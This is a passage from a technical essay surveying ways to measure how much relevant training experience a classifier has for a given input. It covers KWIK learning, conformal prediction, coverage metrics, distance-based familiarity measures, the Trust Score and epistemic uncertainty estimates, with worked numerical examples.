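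A learner could meet these conditions by always saying "I don't know", so the framework also limits how many times the learner may say it in a run, however long the run is. When the set of rules *H* is finite and there is no noise, unanimity among the remaining rules is again enough. After each "I don't know", the learner is told the correct answer, which eliminates at least one rule, so it needs to say "I don't know" at most |*H*| − 1 times.

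In one example, a bar has one patron, the instigator, who always starts a fight unless another patron, the peacemaker, is also there. With 20 regulars there are 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so a learner can predict fights perfectly after answering "I don't know" at most 379 times. It can do this without having seen most of the 1,048,576 different groups the regulars can form.

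In another example, an agent crosses the edges of a network, and the cost of each edge is a weighted sum of three known features with unknown weights. If an edge with the features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1, then an edge with (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, even though the agent has never crossed one like it. The cost of an edge with (0, 0, 1) is still unknown. With *d* features and no noise, the agent needs to answer "I don't know" at most *d* times. Experience can be relevant to an input that looks quite different, and a measure of experience based only on the distance to the nearest examples can miss this.

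A learner that is never allowed to make a mistake can have to answer "I don't know" far more often than one that is allowed a few. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, give an example that amounts to a lock with 2²⁰ possible codes, only one of which opens it. A learner that predicts failure for every code makes at most one mistake. A KWIK learner, which is allowed none, may have to answer "I don't know" 1,048,575 times, because it can't rule out a code until it has seen the result. Sayedi and colleagues show that for any set of 2²⁰ possible rules, allowing one mistake cuts the maximum number of "I don't know" answers to roughly 1,450, and allowing three cuts it to 128. Their learner lets the remaining rules vote and follows the majority if the minority is small enough, so a mistake eliminates most of the remaining rules. Balsubramani (2015),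 in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, describes the margin of this vote as a measure of confidence.

A learner needs more examples when its observations are noisy. Suppose it has to estimate how often a biased coin lands on heads, and it sees one toss each time it says "I don't know". Li and colleagues give (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) as a sufficient number of tosses, where ε is the allowed error and δ is the allowed probability of exceeding it. This is 738 tosses if ε and δ are both 0.05, and halving ε to 0.025 quadruples the number. If the learner could observe the probability itself, one observation would be enough. By this conservative standard, classifier B's 1,000 similar cases in the earlier example are enough to estimate its accuracy on such scans to within five percentage points, but classifier A's ten cases are far too few.

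### Ambiguous training data

*Inductive ambiguity identification* is the problem of detecting inputs whose labels the training data does not determine. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) list it in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* as one of eight research problems in making highly capable AI systems act as their operators intend. They expect such systems to learn what people want from examples, and a system that learns this way should recognise when it is too inexperienced to make a critical decision safely.

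They illustrate the problem with an old parable about a neural network that the US army built to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It did suspiciously well. The photographs of Soviet tanks were from a sunny day and those of American tanks from a cloudy one, and the network had learned to measure brightness. A learner still considering both rules, one about tanks and one about light, would find that they disagreed on an American tank in sunshine, and could ask a person for the label. As in Young's example, more photographs of the original kinds would not help.

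Ordinary training produces a single function, so there is no second one whose disagreement could reveal an ambiguous case. A learner that keeps several rules can still miss the ambiguity if it lacks the right ones. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a cat detector trained only on house cats and dogs. Its data may not show whether a wild cat counts as a cat.

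If the set includes every conceivable rule, then for any new input, some rule that fits the data will label it positive and another will label it negative, so the learner will abstain on everything it has not already seen. A useful set must contain the true rule but be small enough for a realistic amount of data to narrow it down. A developer cannot confirm from the training data alone that the chosen set meets both conditions.

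### When no rule is right, or some labels are wrong

MIRI objects to KWIK learning because "the actual universe won't be in your hypothesis class". In the threshold example, suppose *x* is the dose of a drug, "positive" means that the patient improves, and doses above 20 are harmful. If the training data contains no dose above 12, every remaining threshold rule labels a dose of 25 "positive". The learner has no reason to abstain, so it gives the wrong label. The KWIK protocol would never correct this error, because it provides the correct label only when the learner abstains.

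Wrong labels in the training data can be just as damaging. Suppose the true threshold is 4.5, and someone records a positive example at 6.9 as negative. The remaining thresholds all lie between 6.9 and 7, so they unanimously mislabel everything from 4.5 to 6.9 as negative. Recording a negative example at 2 as positive would do less harm, because no threshold would then fit the data and the learner would detect the contradiction. Even if only 1% of labels are wrong at random, the chance that all 338 training labels are right is about 3%, so the learner would almost always discard the true rule.

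The obvious repair is to tolerate some training errors. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes learners that discard a rule only when its error on the training data is higher than that of the best rule, and traces the approach to a 2011 extension of the unanimous strategy. That extension, El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification*, replaces the guarantee of zero errors with a guarantee that the learner matches the best rule in the set on the inputs it accepts. The best rule may itself be poor, and finding it can take an impractical amount of computation when the labels are noisy.

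In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) adapted KWIK to cases where the learner's candidate rules do not include the true one. Taylor and colleagues consider the result severely limited because the number of labels required can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules.

More recent theory allows some of the inputs to come from an unfamiliar source. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) considers a stream of random inputs into which an adversary inserts unmarked inputs of any kind. The learner's total error counts every wrong label and every abstention on an ordinary input, but not abstentions on inserted ones. Threshold rules illustrate why abstention helps. When all inputs are random, fewer fall into the gap as it shrinks, so the number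 of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. But an adversary can keep choosing points inside the gap, and a learner that must always answer can get every one wrong. If the learner may abstain and already knows how ordinary inputs are distributed, its total error again grows only with the logarithm, multiplied by the square of the VC dimension.

In practice nobody knows that distribution exactly. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) reports that without this knowledge, even with some very simple sets of rules, a learner must make at least about √*T* wrong labels or √*T* needless abstentions over *T* inputs, which is on the order of 1,000 for a million inputs. Montasser's learner works with arbitrary labels, when no rule is right. For linear classifiers, both its needless abstentions and its mistakes beyond those of the best rule can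 be held to about *T* to the power 2/3, or 10,000 in a million, before constants and smaller factors. As shares of the total, both shrink towards zero as *T* grows. However, the best rule's mistakes must be added to the learner's total, and the learner still needs the correct label after each input it has labelled, which operational data seldom provides.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* needs no set of candidate rules and tolerates noisy labels. It works with any classifier and returns a set of labels, which should contain the true one at a rate chosen by the user, such as 95%. The developer first picks a score for how strange a label looks on an input. In *Toward Explainable Uncertainty*, Fern and Dietterich score a neural network's labels by dividing the highest output among the other labels by the output for the label in question. If a network gives 0.80 to "hybrid", 0.15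 to "animal" and 0.05 to "human", the scores are 0.19, 5.3 and 16.

The developer then computes the same score for the true labels of *n* calibration examples that were not used in training. A candidate label on a new input gets the p-value

(1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high) / (*n* + 1).

At the 95% level, the method drops every label with a p-value of 0.05 or less. Suppose the highest score among 19 calibration examples is 4. "Animal" and "human" both score above 4, so each has a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05, and the method drops both, leaving only "hybrid".

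With 19 examples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. With 18 it is 0.053, so the method could never rule out a label at the 95% level, however extreme the network's output. Ruling out a label takes at least 99 examples at the 99% level and 999 at the 99.9% level. Unlike the network's own confidence, the strength of these claims depends directly on the amount of evidence.

The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new input is equally likely. The true label's score on the new input is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it ranks as the strangest one time in 20. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than independent draws from one source, but a distribution shift usually breaks it.

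The 95% success rate is an average over inputs and over possible calibration sets. With only 19 examples, about one calibration set in seven will give a long-run success rate below 90%. With 999 examples, the long-run rate is rarely more than 1.5 points from 95%. A developer who wants the guarantee to hold for each category separately needs at least 19 calibration examples of each, including the rarest.

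Fern and Dietterich tested the method on inputs for which no available label was right. They withheld one category from the training data of several random forests, and they gave images from the computer game NetHack to a network trained on CIFAR-10. The correct response was to return an empty set of labels, but in all but one case the systems almost never did. The method had worked almost ideally on familiar data. A score built from a network's outputs is low whenever the network is confident in a label, so the method accepts that label even when it is wrong. Taylor and colleagues add that being right 95% of the time is not good enough where a single error could be very harmful.

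### Combinations of conditions

Every guarantee so far depends on training or calibration data that represents the inputs the classifier receives in use. *Combinatorial coverage*, a measure borrowed from software testing, is one way to check this without labels. Testers have found that most software faults occur when two, three or four components interact, so they test small combinations of settings instead of every configuration.

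Driving scenes might be described by four yes-or-no conditions: night, rain, pedestrians and roadworks. Each of the six pairs of conditions has four possible settings, such as "night, no rain", which makes 24 pairwise settings. If a dataset of a million scenes had no rainy nights and no roadworks at night, it would cover 22 of the 24 pairwise settings, or 92%, but only 10 of the 16 complete combinations.

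A dataset can also cover all 24 settings with only five scenes: one with none of the four conditions, and four that each lack exactly one. Five scenes are too few to train a trustworthy classifier, so a developer also has to count the examples within each combination. Showing that the error rate on rainy nights is below 1% takes about 300 rainy-night checks without an error. If one scene in a thousand is a rainy night, random collection would need about 300,000 scenes to supply those checks, while collecting only on rainy nights would need about 300.

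*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) presents a method for finding combinations of attributes that have too few examples in a dataset, so that its owner can collect more. The number of combinations grows so fast with the number of attributes that a human expert must choose which attributes matter and rule out unrealistic combinations. In one of the paper's experiments, a classifier had acceptable accuracy on a random test set but poor accuracy on minority groups.

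Lanus and colleagues proposed a version that compares two datasets, which avoids counting combinations that never occur in reality. It divides the number of combinations found in the second dataset but not the first by the number found in the second. If the first is the training data and the second is operational data, a result of 0 means the training data contains every combination met in use, and 1 means it contains none. A rainy night with roadworks and no pedestrians has six pairwise combinations, two of which are missing from the million scenes above, so it would score 0.33. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) used coverage to choose images of handwritten digits and reported that it can produce harder tests, as well as training sets that make classifiers more robust.

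It is less clear whether missing combinations predict errors. In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, Cody and Freeman (2023) trained three simple types of classifier on six public datasets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They split the test examples into those each classifier got right and those it got wrong, then measured what share of the combinations in the training data was absent from each group. This share differed between the two groups in every case but one, which they take as evidence that coverage can predict errors.

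Group size is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. On the rice data, a decision tree with 92% accuracy would get about 700 test examples right and 60 wrong, and 60 examples will lack more combinations than 700 whatever the classifier does. The only case with almost no difference was a tree with 48% accuracy, where the two groups were nearly equal in size. The measurement is also less useful than its reverse. Somebody deciding whether to trust a label wants to know which combinations in the new data are missing from the training data, and Cody and Freeman report that this correlated more weakly with error.

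They also tried to improve the measure by first transforming the features so that different categories were further apart. This widened the difference between the groups in 10 of 18 comparisons, narrowed it in three and left it about the same in five. But they fitted the transformations to all the data, including the test labels, which a deployed system would not have.

Theory also gives a reason to expect a loose connection. In the network with weighted edges, the learner could work out the cost of a combination it had never seen because the features' effects added up. If rain and darkness each make a pedestrian harder to see, and their effects add up in the same way, a classifier that has learned about each separately may cope with a rainy night. It may fail if wet roads at night produce reflections that occur in neither condition alone. Training data that lacks a combination doesn't show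 whether its conditions interact.

### The smallest sufficient training set

A developer can also test how much data is enough by plotting a *learning curve*, which shows a classifier's accuracy against the number of training examples. The bounds above roughly indicate its shape. Without noise, halving the guaranteed error takes about twice as much data, while halving the uncertainty in an estimated probability takes four times as much. If the curve has flattened, more examples of the same kind will probably improve accuracy only slightly.

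Williams and Kovalerchuk (2025), in *Quantifying AI Model Trust as a Model Sureness Measure*, look for the smallest training set that lets a classifier reach a chosen accuracy on the test data, such as 95%. Their method repeatedly adds or removes examples and retrains the classifier until it reaches that accuracy. The classifier's "model sureness" is the share of the original examples that proved unnecessary. In three case studies, on irises, breast cancer and handwritten digits, they could usually remove between 20% and 80% of the training data, and about half on average. For the digits, 9,600 of the 60,000 training images gave comparable accuracy.

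A large training set can therefore contain much less useful experience than its size suggests. But if a rare kind of input makes up 1% of the test data, the method could discard every training example of it and lose at most one percentage point of accuracy.

Reusing the same test data also makes it a weaker check. The rule of three assumes that the classifier was chosen without using the test data, but picking the best of many retrained classifiers favours those that happen to do well on that particular sample. The formula for choosing among |*H*| rules gives the size of the correction. If a developer tries 1,000 classifiers and keeps one that makes no errors on the test data, they need about 990 examples instead of 300 to show that its error rate is below 1%.

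## How can experience near a single input be measured?

A dataset of a million examples may contain only a few that resemble a particular input. To count them, a program has to compare the input with the training data, which requires a measure of distance. The same input can have many close examples under one measure and few under another.

### Distance to the nearest examples

The most direct method is to calculate the distance from the input to every training example and keep the *k* smallest distances. Their average, or the largest of them, measures how isolated the input is. Most programs use Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature.

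The measured distance between two inputs depends on the units. Suppose a hospital's classifier uses age and temperature, and a new patient is 40 years old with a temperature of 39.5 °C. One patient in the training data was 41 with a normal temperature of 36.6 °C, and another was 46 with 39.4 °C. In raw numbers the 41-year-old is closer, at a distance of 3.1 against 6.0. But one degree is a much larger difference in body temperature than one year is in age. If the standard deviation is 20 years for age and 0.8 °C for temperature, dividing each difference by its standard deviation changes the distances to 3.6 and 0.3, which makes the 46-year-old much closer.

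The choice of *k* also matters. If *k* is 1, a single stray example can make an input look familiar. A large *k* reduces this risk, but it can include examples that have little to do with the input. *Why is the prediction wrong?* (2023) uses a *k* of 5% of the dataset, chosen by trial and error, which is 50 neighbours among 1,000 examples and 50,000 among a million. A fixed share works for comparing inputs within one dataset, but it hides growth in experience, because when the data doubles, *k* doubles too and the distance to the *k*th neighbour stays about the same.

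With a fixed *k*, the distance shrinks as data accumulates, but very slowly if there are many features. For data spread evenly over *d* dimensions, halving the distance takes about 2<sup>*d*</sup> times as many examples, which is four times as many in two dimensions and about a million times in 20. Real data usually varies in far fewer ways than it has features. Otherwise, nearest-neighbour methods would be hopeless for images.

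These methods must also keep the training data and search it for every new input. With 50,000 examples of 512 features each, a plain search compares about 26 million pairs of numbers per input. Search indexes and approximate methods reduce this number considerably.

### Distance to each class

*Mahalanobis distance* avoids the search by replacing the training examples with a summary. The program calculates the average example of each class, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The squared distance from an input *x* to a class is then

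(*x* − μ) Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)ᵀ.

The smallest distance to any class shows how unusual the input is.

Mahalanobis distance, unlike Euclidean distance, takes account of correlation. Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.9 in some class. One person is a standard deviation above average in both, and another is equally tall but a standard deviation below average in weight. By Euclidean distance, both are 1.41 standard deviations from the average. By Mahalanobis distance, the tall, heavy person is 1.03 away and the tall, light person is 4.47 away, because few tall people in the class are light.

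For ten classes and 512 features, the summary takes about 267,000 numbers, regardless of the number of examples. The program has to invert Σ, which it can't do without some adjustment if there are fewer examples than features.

A class with 100 examples can have the same average and covariance as one with 100,000, so a distance computed from these two statistics doesn't show which class has more data. It also doesn't show gaps within a class. If half of a class's examples lie near 0 and the other half near 10, the average is 5, so an input at 5 gets a distance of zero even though no examples are nearby.

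### Distances inside a network

Comparing photographs pixel by pixel works poorly. Moving a picture of a cat slightly to the left changes almost every pixel, while pictures of a cat and a dog on the same lawn may match closely. Most methods for images therefore compare *representations*, the intermediate lists of numbers that a network computes from an image. They usually use the representation from the penultimate layer, just before the raw scores, where images of the same category tend to lie close together.

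*Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty* (2019) describes a system that stores representations of the training examples in a database. For each new input, it looks up the nearest neighbours and uses their distances to estimate the density of training data around the input. It also counts how many neighbours have the label the classifier chose. A second model uses this information to predict whether the label is wrong. The count is useful because a dense region can still contain a mixture of categories.

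*Machine metacognition improves classification performance and uncertainty quantification* applies a similar method to dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin). An EfficientNet network learned to recognise melanoma from 10,000 images. A nearest-neighbour search on its penultimate layer was then used to estimate familiarity with each image, through a composite measure of how consistent the image's neighbourhood was. Simple logistic classifiers received the network's softmax outputs, the neighbourhood measures, or both.

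The comparison used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Adding the neighbourhood measures to the softmax outputs substantially improved sensitivity and identification, especially for errors made with high confidence, which conviction alone is least likely to expose. The study covers one network and one diagnosis, and its combined classifier had more information to work with. The result is good evidence that neighbourhoods contain information the output probabilities lack, but weaker evidence that familiarity is useful by itself.

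A doctor can also look directly at the past cases nearest to a new one. In *Latent Space Analysis for Interpretable Uncertainty in Melanoma Classification* (2025), a lesion had a risk score of 49.5%, and its three nearest cases were two moles and a melanoma. The paper suggests retrieving such cases when the score is near 50%. A doctor who follows that rule would see no comparison cases when the classifier is confident but wrong.

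A developer still has to choose a layer. Early layers typically respond to edges and colours, so distances there reflect general appearance. Late layers respond more to the features that distinguish the training categories. Retraining the network changes all the distances, so the program has to recompute every stored representation.

### The Trust Score

Distance to the nearest examples of any kind doesn't show whether they support the chosen label. The *Trust Score*, which comes from Jiang, Kim and colleagues, in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018), compares two distances:

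Trust Score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class).

Before measuring, the program can remove the most isolated share of each class's examples, which may be outliers or mistakes. It judges isolation by the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour. Then it finds the closest remaining example of each class. A score above 1 means the predicted class is the nearest, and a score below 1 means a nearest-neighbour classifier would have chosen another label. The method needs nothing from the classifier except its label, so it works with any classifier.

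Jiang and colleagues tested the Trust Score on five standard datasets with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. It identified right and wrong labels more precisely than the classifiers' own confidence did. Its advantage shrank as they trained a digit-recognition network to higher accuracy. On larger image datasets it offered little or no improvement, and they call the result on CIFAR-100, where the network was 70% accurate, essentially negative. They saw little difference between network layers in these image tests.

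Other researchers have had less success with the Trust Score. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) compares several ways of spotting a network's mistakes. Its results include 14 datasets, on subjects from mammograms to fish eggs, and the Trust Score did worse than the network's highest output probability on 12 of them. Someone who wants to use the Trust Score should probably test it against that probability on their own data first.

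Jiang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions and with enough data, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. The amount of data needed depends on the number of ways the data really varies, which can be much smaller than the number of features. But even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where classes overlap, so a label with a high score can still be wrong.

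The Trust Score divides an input's distance from the nearest other class by its distance from the predicted class. This removes information about how far the input is from the data, which is a serious limitation for measuring experience. An input 6 units from the nearest other class and 2 from the predicted class scores 3. An input at distances of 60 and 20 also scores 3, although it is ten times as far from the nearest example.

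The ratio does become low when an input is extremely far from the data. Suppose the closest example of the predicted class is 4 units from an example of another class. An input 1,000 units from the first example is at most 1,004 units from the second, so its ratio is at most 1,004/1,000, or 1.004. But an input halfway between two classes also scores about 1, even when there is plenty of data nearby. A low score can therefore mean either that the input is near both classes or that there is no relevant data. Reporting the distance to the predicted class alongside the ratio would distinguish these cases.

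### Familiarity conviction

*Familiarity conviction* is a measure of how unusual an input is relative to the training data, and despite its name it has nothing to do with how sure a classifier is of its label. Hazard, Fusting and colleagues (2019), in *Natively Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, developed it at the software company Diveplane. It belongs to a family of ratios that all have the form

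expected surprisal / observed surprisal.

The *surprisal* of an event with probability *p* is −ln *p*. An event that is certain to happen has a surprisal of 0, a coin landing on heads 0.69, and a one-in-a-thousand event 6.9. Dividing the average surprisal by an input's surprisal gives a ratio of 1 if the input is as surprising as average and 0.5 if it is twice as surprising. A ratio of 0 means the input's surprisal is infinite, so the model gave it a probability of 0. A very large ratio means the input is so predictable that removing it from the data would change almost nothing.

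To calculate familiarity conviction, the program finds each point's "distance contribution", the harmonic mean of the distances to its *k* nearest neighbours. For distances of 1, 2 and 4, this is 3/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or about 1.7. The program divides each contribution by the total, so that the shares add up to 1 like probabilities. For each point, it then replaces that point's share with the average share and measures how much the distribution changes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A point's familiarity conviction is the average change over all points divided by the change for that point.

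A point can therefore get a low value by being either unusually close to its neighbours or unusually far from them. Hazard and colleagues give the example of data arranged in a regular grid. If the grid points are 10 units apart and *k* is 3, a normal point has a distance contribution of 10. A new point 0.1 units from one of them has a contribution of about 0.3, so its familiarity conviction is low. The new point would still be easy to label, since there is an example right next to it. Familiarity conviction thus measures how well a point fits the pattern of the data, which is different from experience.

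*Surprisal Driven k-NN for Robust and Interpretable Nonparametric Learning* (Banerjee, Hazard and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler alternative called similarity conviction. It divides the average distance contribution of a point's neighbours by the point's own distance contribution. A near-duplicate gets a high value, and only isolated points get a low one. Most of the researchers worked for Howso, a company that develops this technology.

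Banerjee and colleagues tested similarity conviction and familiarity conviction on 20 datasets with known anomalies, counting a point as an anomaly if its conviction was below 0.7. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that were right and has a maximum of 1. Similarity conviction averaged 0.49 and familiarity conviction 0.32, while the best of six established methods averaged 0.45. Familiarity conviction was also slower to compute, though they expect it to be better at finding some points that are suspiciously close to others. The test covered only anomaly detection, so it doesn't show how well either measure predicts a classifier's mistakes.

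Both ratios are relative to the dataset. An average point scores about 1 whether there are 100 training examples or 100,000, so neither ratio can show that one classifier has more experience than another.

### Counting similar examples

Scientists who make environmental maps face the same problem. They take measurements at a limited number of places, train a model to predict them from local conditions such as temperature and rainfall, and use it to fill in the rest of the map. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, mention a world map of soil worms that included central Africa and north-east Asia without training data from either region. They propose marking the *area of applicability*, where the error measured in testing should still hold on average. Their models predict quantities, but the same calculation works for a classifier.

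The program first rescales every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and multiplies it by its importance to the trained model, so a difference in a feature the model hardly uses adds little distance. It then finds the distance from a new place to the nearest training example and divides that by the average distance between training examples. The result is the *dissimilarity index*. In one illustration, the nearest example is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 1.07.

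The cut-off comes from cross-validation, in which developers split the training data into parts and test the model on each part after training it on the others. The program calculates each training example's index using only examples from other parts. These values show how dissimilar the test cases were to the training data when the developers measured the model's error. Meyer and Pebesma first set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of these values. Their 2021 version, as *waywiser* (2023) describes it, instead uses the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles. If the 75th percentile is 0.3 and the 25th is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.6.

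Meyer and Pebesma trained a random forest on 50 places in a simulated map of Europe, where the true values were known. Cross-validation estimated a typical error of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the actual error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it. The index correlated with the true error at 0.71, or at 0.62 without the importance weights. Disagreement among the forest's trees, an ensemble measure, did not follow the pattern of the errors.

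This test was unusually favourable because the simulated quantity depended exactly on the features. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker connection where the features predict the outcome poorly. They also point out that replacing a feature with its logarithm could greatly change the measured distances, and therefore the area of applicability, without changing a random forest's predictions.

The dissimilarity index also relies on a single nearest example, so it can't distinguish an input with one neighbour from an input with ten if the closest is equally far away. In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) use the same cut-off but count all the training examples within it, a measure they call *local point density*. In their illustration, one new point has ten similar examples, another has one and a third has none. This measure comes close to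 experience in the full sense because it takes both number and distance into account.

Schumacher and colleagues tested the count of similar examples on simulated maps of Europe, each based on 100 sampled places. When the places were chosen at random, the error was 0.10 over the whole map and 0.044 where there was at least one similar example. When the places lay in ten clusters, the errors were 0.11 and 0.078. Within the mapped area, errors were generally smaller where the count was higher.

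But the clustered training data had the higher average count, 26 against 15, even though the model trained on it was less accurate. This is partly because each model has its own cut-off for similarity, so a count of 26 from one model is not necessarily better than 15 from another. Examples crowded into a few places can also raise the average count while leaving other places without any.

The calculation does not take much computation for data of this size. One of Schumacher and colleagues' examples, a map of plant species in South America, has 226,962 squares and 703 training places, which means calculating about 160 million distances. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), which describes software for the method, notes that a user can calculate the cut-off once and reuse it when processing a large map in pieces.

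A count doesn't measure how well the classifier handled the examples counted. *Why is the prediction wrong?* also records the classifier's accuracy on an input's neighbours, and the average distances to neighbours with the same label and with a different one. Accuracy and count together give the kind of record that distinguished classifier A, with nine right out of ten, from classifier B, with 900 out of 1,000. As with any check of accuracy, the classifier must not have trained on those neighbours.

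### Why an unfamiliar object can look familiar

All these measures depend on the features they use, and a network's internal features can omit what makes an input new. Suppose a network has to separate cats from trucks using two measurements. The first is near 1 for cats and near −1 for trucks, while the second is always close to 0. The second measurement doesn't help separate the two classes, so the network's representation may contain only the first. A dog with the values 1 and 50 would then be about 50 units from the nearest cat in the original measurements but almost zero units away in the network's representation.

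Li and colleagues produced this effect with real photographs in their 2025 critique of out-of-distribution detection. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then showed it dogs. The dogs' representations overlapped almost entirely with the cats', presumably because features such as fur and legs are enough to tell a cat from a truck. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar categories with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing.

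A better distance formula could not have fixed this, because the necessary information was missing. To estimate how much is missing in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on representations of familiar and unfamiliar images. Real detectors can't be trained this way, since nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar images will be. Even with this advantage, the classifiers could not completely separate the two groups. On a hard set of unfamiliar images, they fell more than 5% short of the maximum AUROC, even when the representations came from a very large network pretrained on internet images.

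Networks can also have the opposite problem of too many irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in the representation that best separated a particular unfamiliar dataset, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect can't choose the right features.

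Li and colleagues object to distance, as they do to low confidence, because features far from those seen in training don't show that an input comes from a different source. In their simplest example, which has one feature, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Inputs at −2 and 2 are equally unusual under a perfect model of the familiar data, but an input at −2 is almost certainly familiar. Ranking inputs by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking them from low to high gives 0.92, but requires knowing on which side the unfamiliar inputs lie.

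I would not conclude from this that distance is useless.

The experiments show that a small distance between an input and the training examples, measured inside a network, is weak evidence of experience, because the network can represent a new kind of object much as it represents familiar ones. A large distance is still a reason for caution.

A classifier can also mislabel familiar inputs. Suppose a skin lesion has 1,000 close neighbours in the training data, 700 malignant and 300 benign. This lesion would rate highly on every measure of experience, but if nothing in the features separates the two groups, the best available label is "malignant", which will be wrong three times in ten.

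### Preserving distance or predicting errors

One reply to this criticism is to build networks that preserve distance. A developer can require that the distance between any two inputs inside the network stays within fixed multiples of their original distance. If the lower multiple is 0.5, the dog that started 50 units from the nearest cat must end up at least 25 units away, so the network can no longer map it to the same point as a cat.

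Residual networks can do this because each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. If the correction changes by at most a tenth as much as the input does, each layer keeps at least nine tenths of any distance. Ten such layers keep at least 35%, which leaves the dog at least 17 units from the cats. If the correction can change by up to half as much as the input, ten layers guarantee only 0.1%, or 0.05 units. A useful guarantee therefore restricts what each layer can compute.

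The original distances also have to reflect differences that matter for the classification. A network that preserves pixel distances between images will preserve differences in lighting and background, and may treat a familiar cat in an unusual room as new. Keeping more information does not solve the problem of irrelevant features.

Developers can instead train a classifier with an extra category for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. The extra category worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training a network to be unsure about a broad collection of unrelated images improved detection of most new categories, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar ones.

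Other researchers regard novelty as the wrong target and try to predict errors directly. A made-up example shows how much the two goals can differ. Of 1,000 inputs, 900 are familiar, and the classifier mislabels 45 of them. Another 70 show known categories in a new style, and it mislabels 7. The last 30 belong to categories it has never seen, so it mislabels all of them. A perfect novelty detector would flag the 100 unfamiliar inputs, which would catch only 37 of the 82 errors and hold back 63 correct labels.

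A text experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates the difference. Their classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and was 96.3% accurate on familiar sentence pairs. They set an uncertainty cut-off that 95% of familiar pairs passed. More than 90% of pairs from two other collections also passed, which counts as a failure to detect novelty. But one of those collections, SNLI, uses the same three labels, so the classifier may have labelled many of its passing pairs correctly.

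*Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* proposes a detector that targets errors. It was tested on the same 14 datasets as the Trust Score, which did badly on most of them. The detector beat the network's highest output probability on all 14, though often by a small margin.

Predicting errors is a better goal than detecting new inputs when a user must decide whether to act on a label, because the label can be right even if the input is new. But an error detector also learns from labelled examples, so if it has learned only from mistakes on cats and trucks, its predictions about dogs are guesses beyond its data.

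## Do a classifier's uncertainty estimates shrink as its experience grows?

A developer can estimate a classifier's epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from lack of knowledge, instead of measuring distances to the training examples. If the estimate reflects experience, it should fall when the classifier learns from more examples relevant to the input. Several popular methods fail this test under some conditions.

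Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) formalize this test in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*. If one training dataset contains all of another, a classifier's uncertainty at any input should be no higher when it is trained on the larger one. In practice this can hold only on average, because a surprising label can make the classifier less certain.

Fellaji and colleagues prove that a learner's average uncertainty never rises after another training example if the learner follows Bayes' rule exactly and the examples are independent. A particular example can still raise it. Suppose a learner gives rule A a probability of 90% and rule B 10%, and the two rules assign opposite labels to a new input. Its uncertainty about that input is 0.47 on the normalised entropy scale, where 1 means that both labels are equally likely. If it then receives a training label that had a 10% chance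 under rule A and a 90% chance under rule B, the rules become equally probable and the uncertainty rises to 1. But the learner should expect such a label only 18% of the time. In the other 82% of cases, the label supports rule A and the uncertainty falls to about 0.1, so the average after one more example is 0.26.

### How ensembles estimate uncertainty

A *deep ensemble* is a group of networks with the same design and training data but different random seeds, which set each network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. A *Bayesian neural network* instead uses a probability distribution over all possible weights, which nobody can calculate exactly for a large network. One approximation that takes little computation, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off a random selection of units each time the network labels an input, so a single trained network gives many slightly different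 answers to the same input.

All these methods produce several sets of probabilities for one input, and the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty is

(entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of the predictions).

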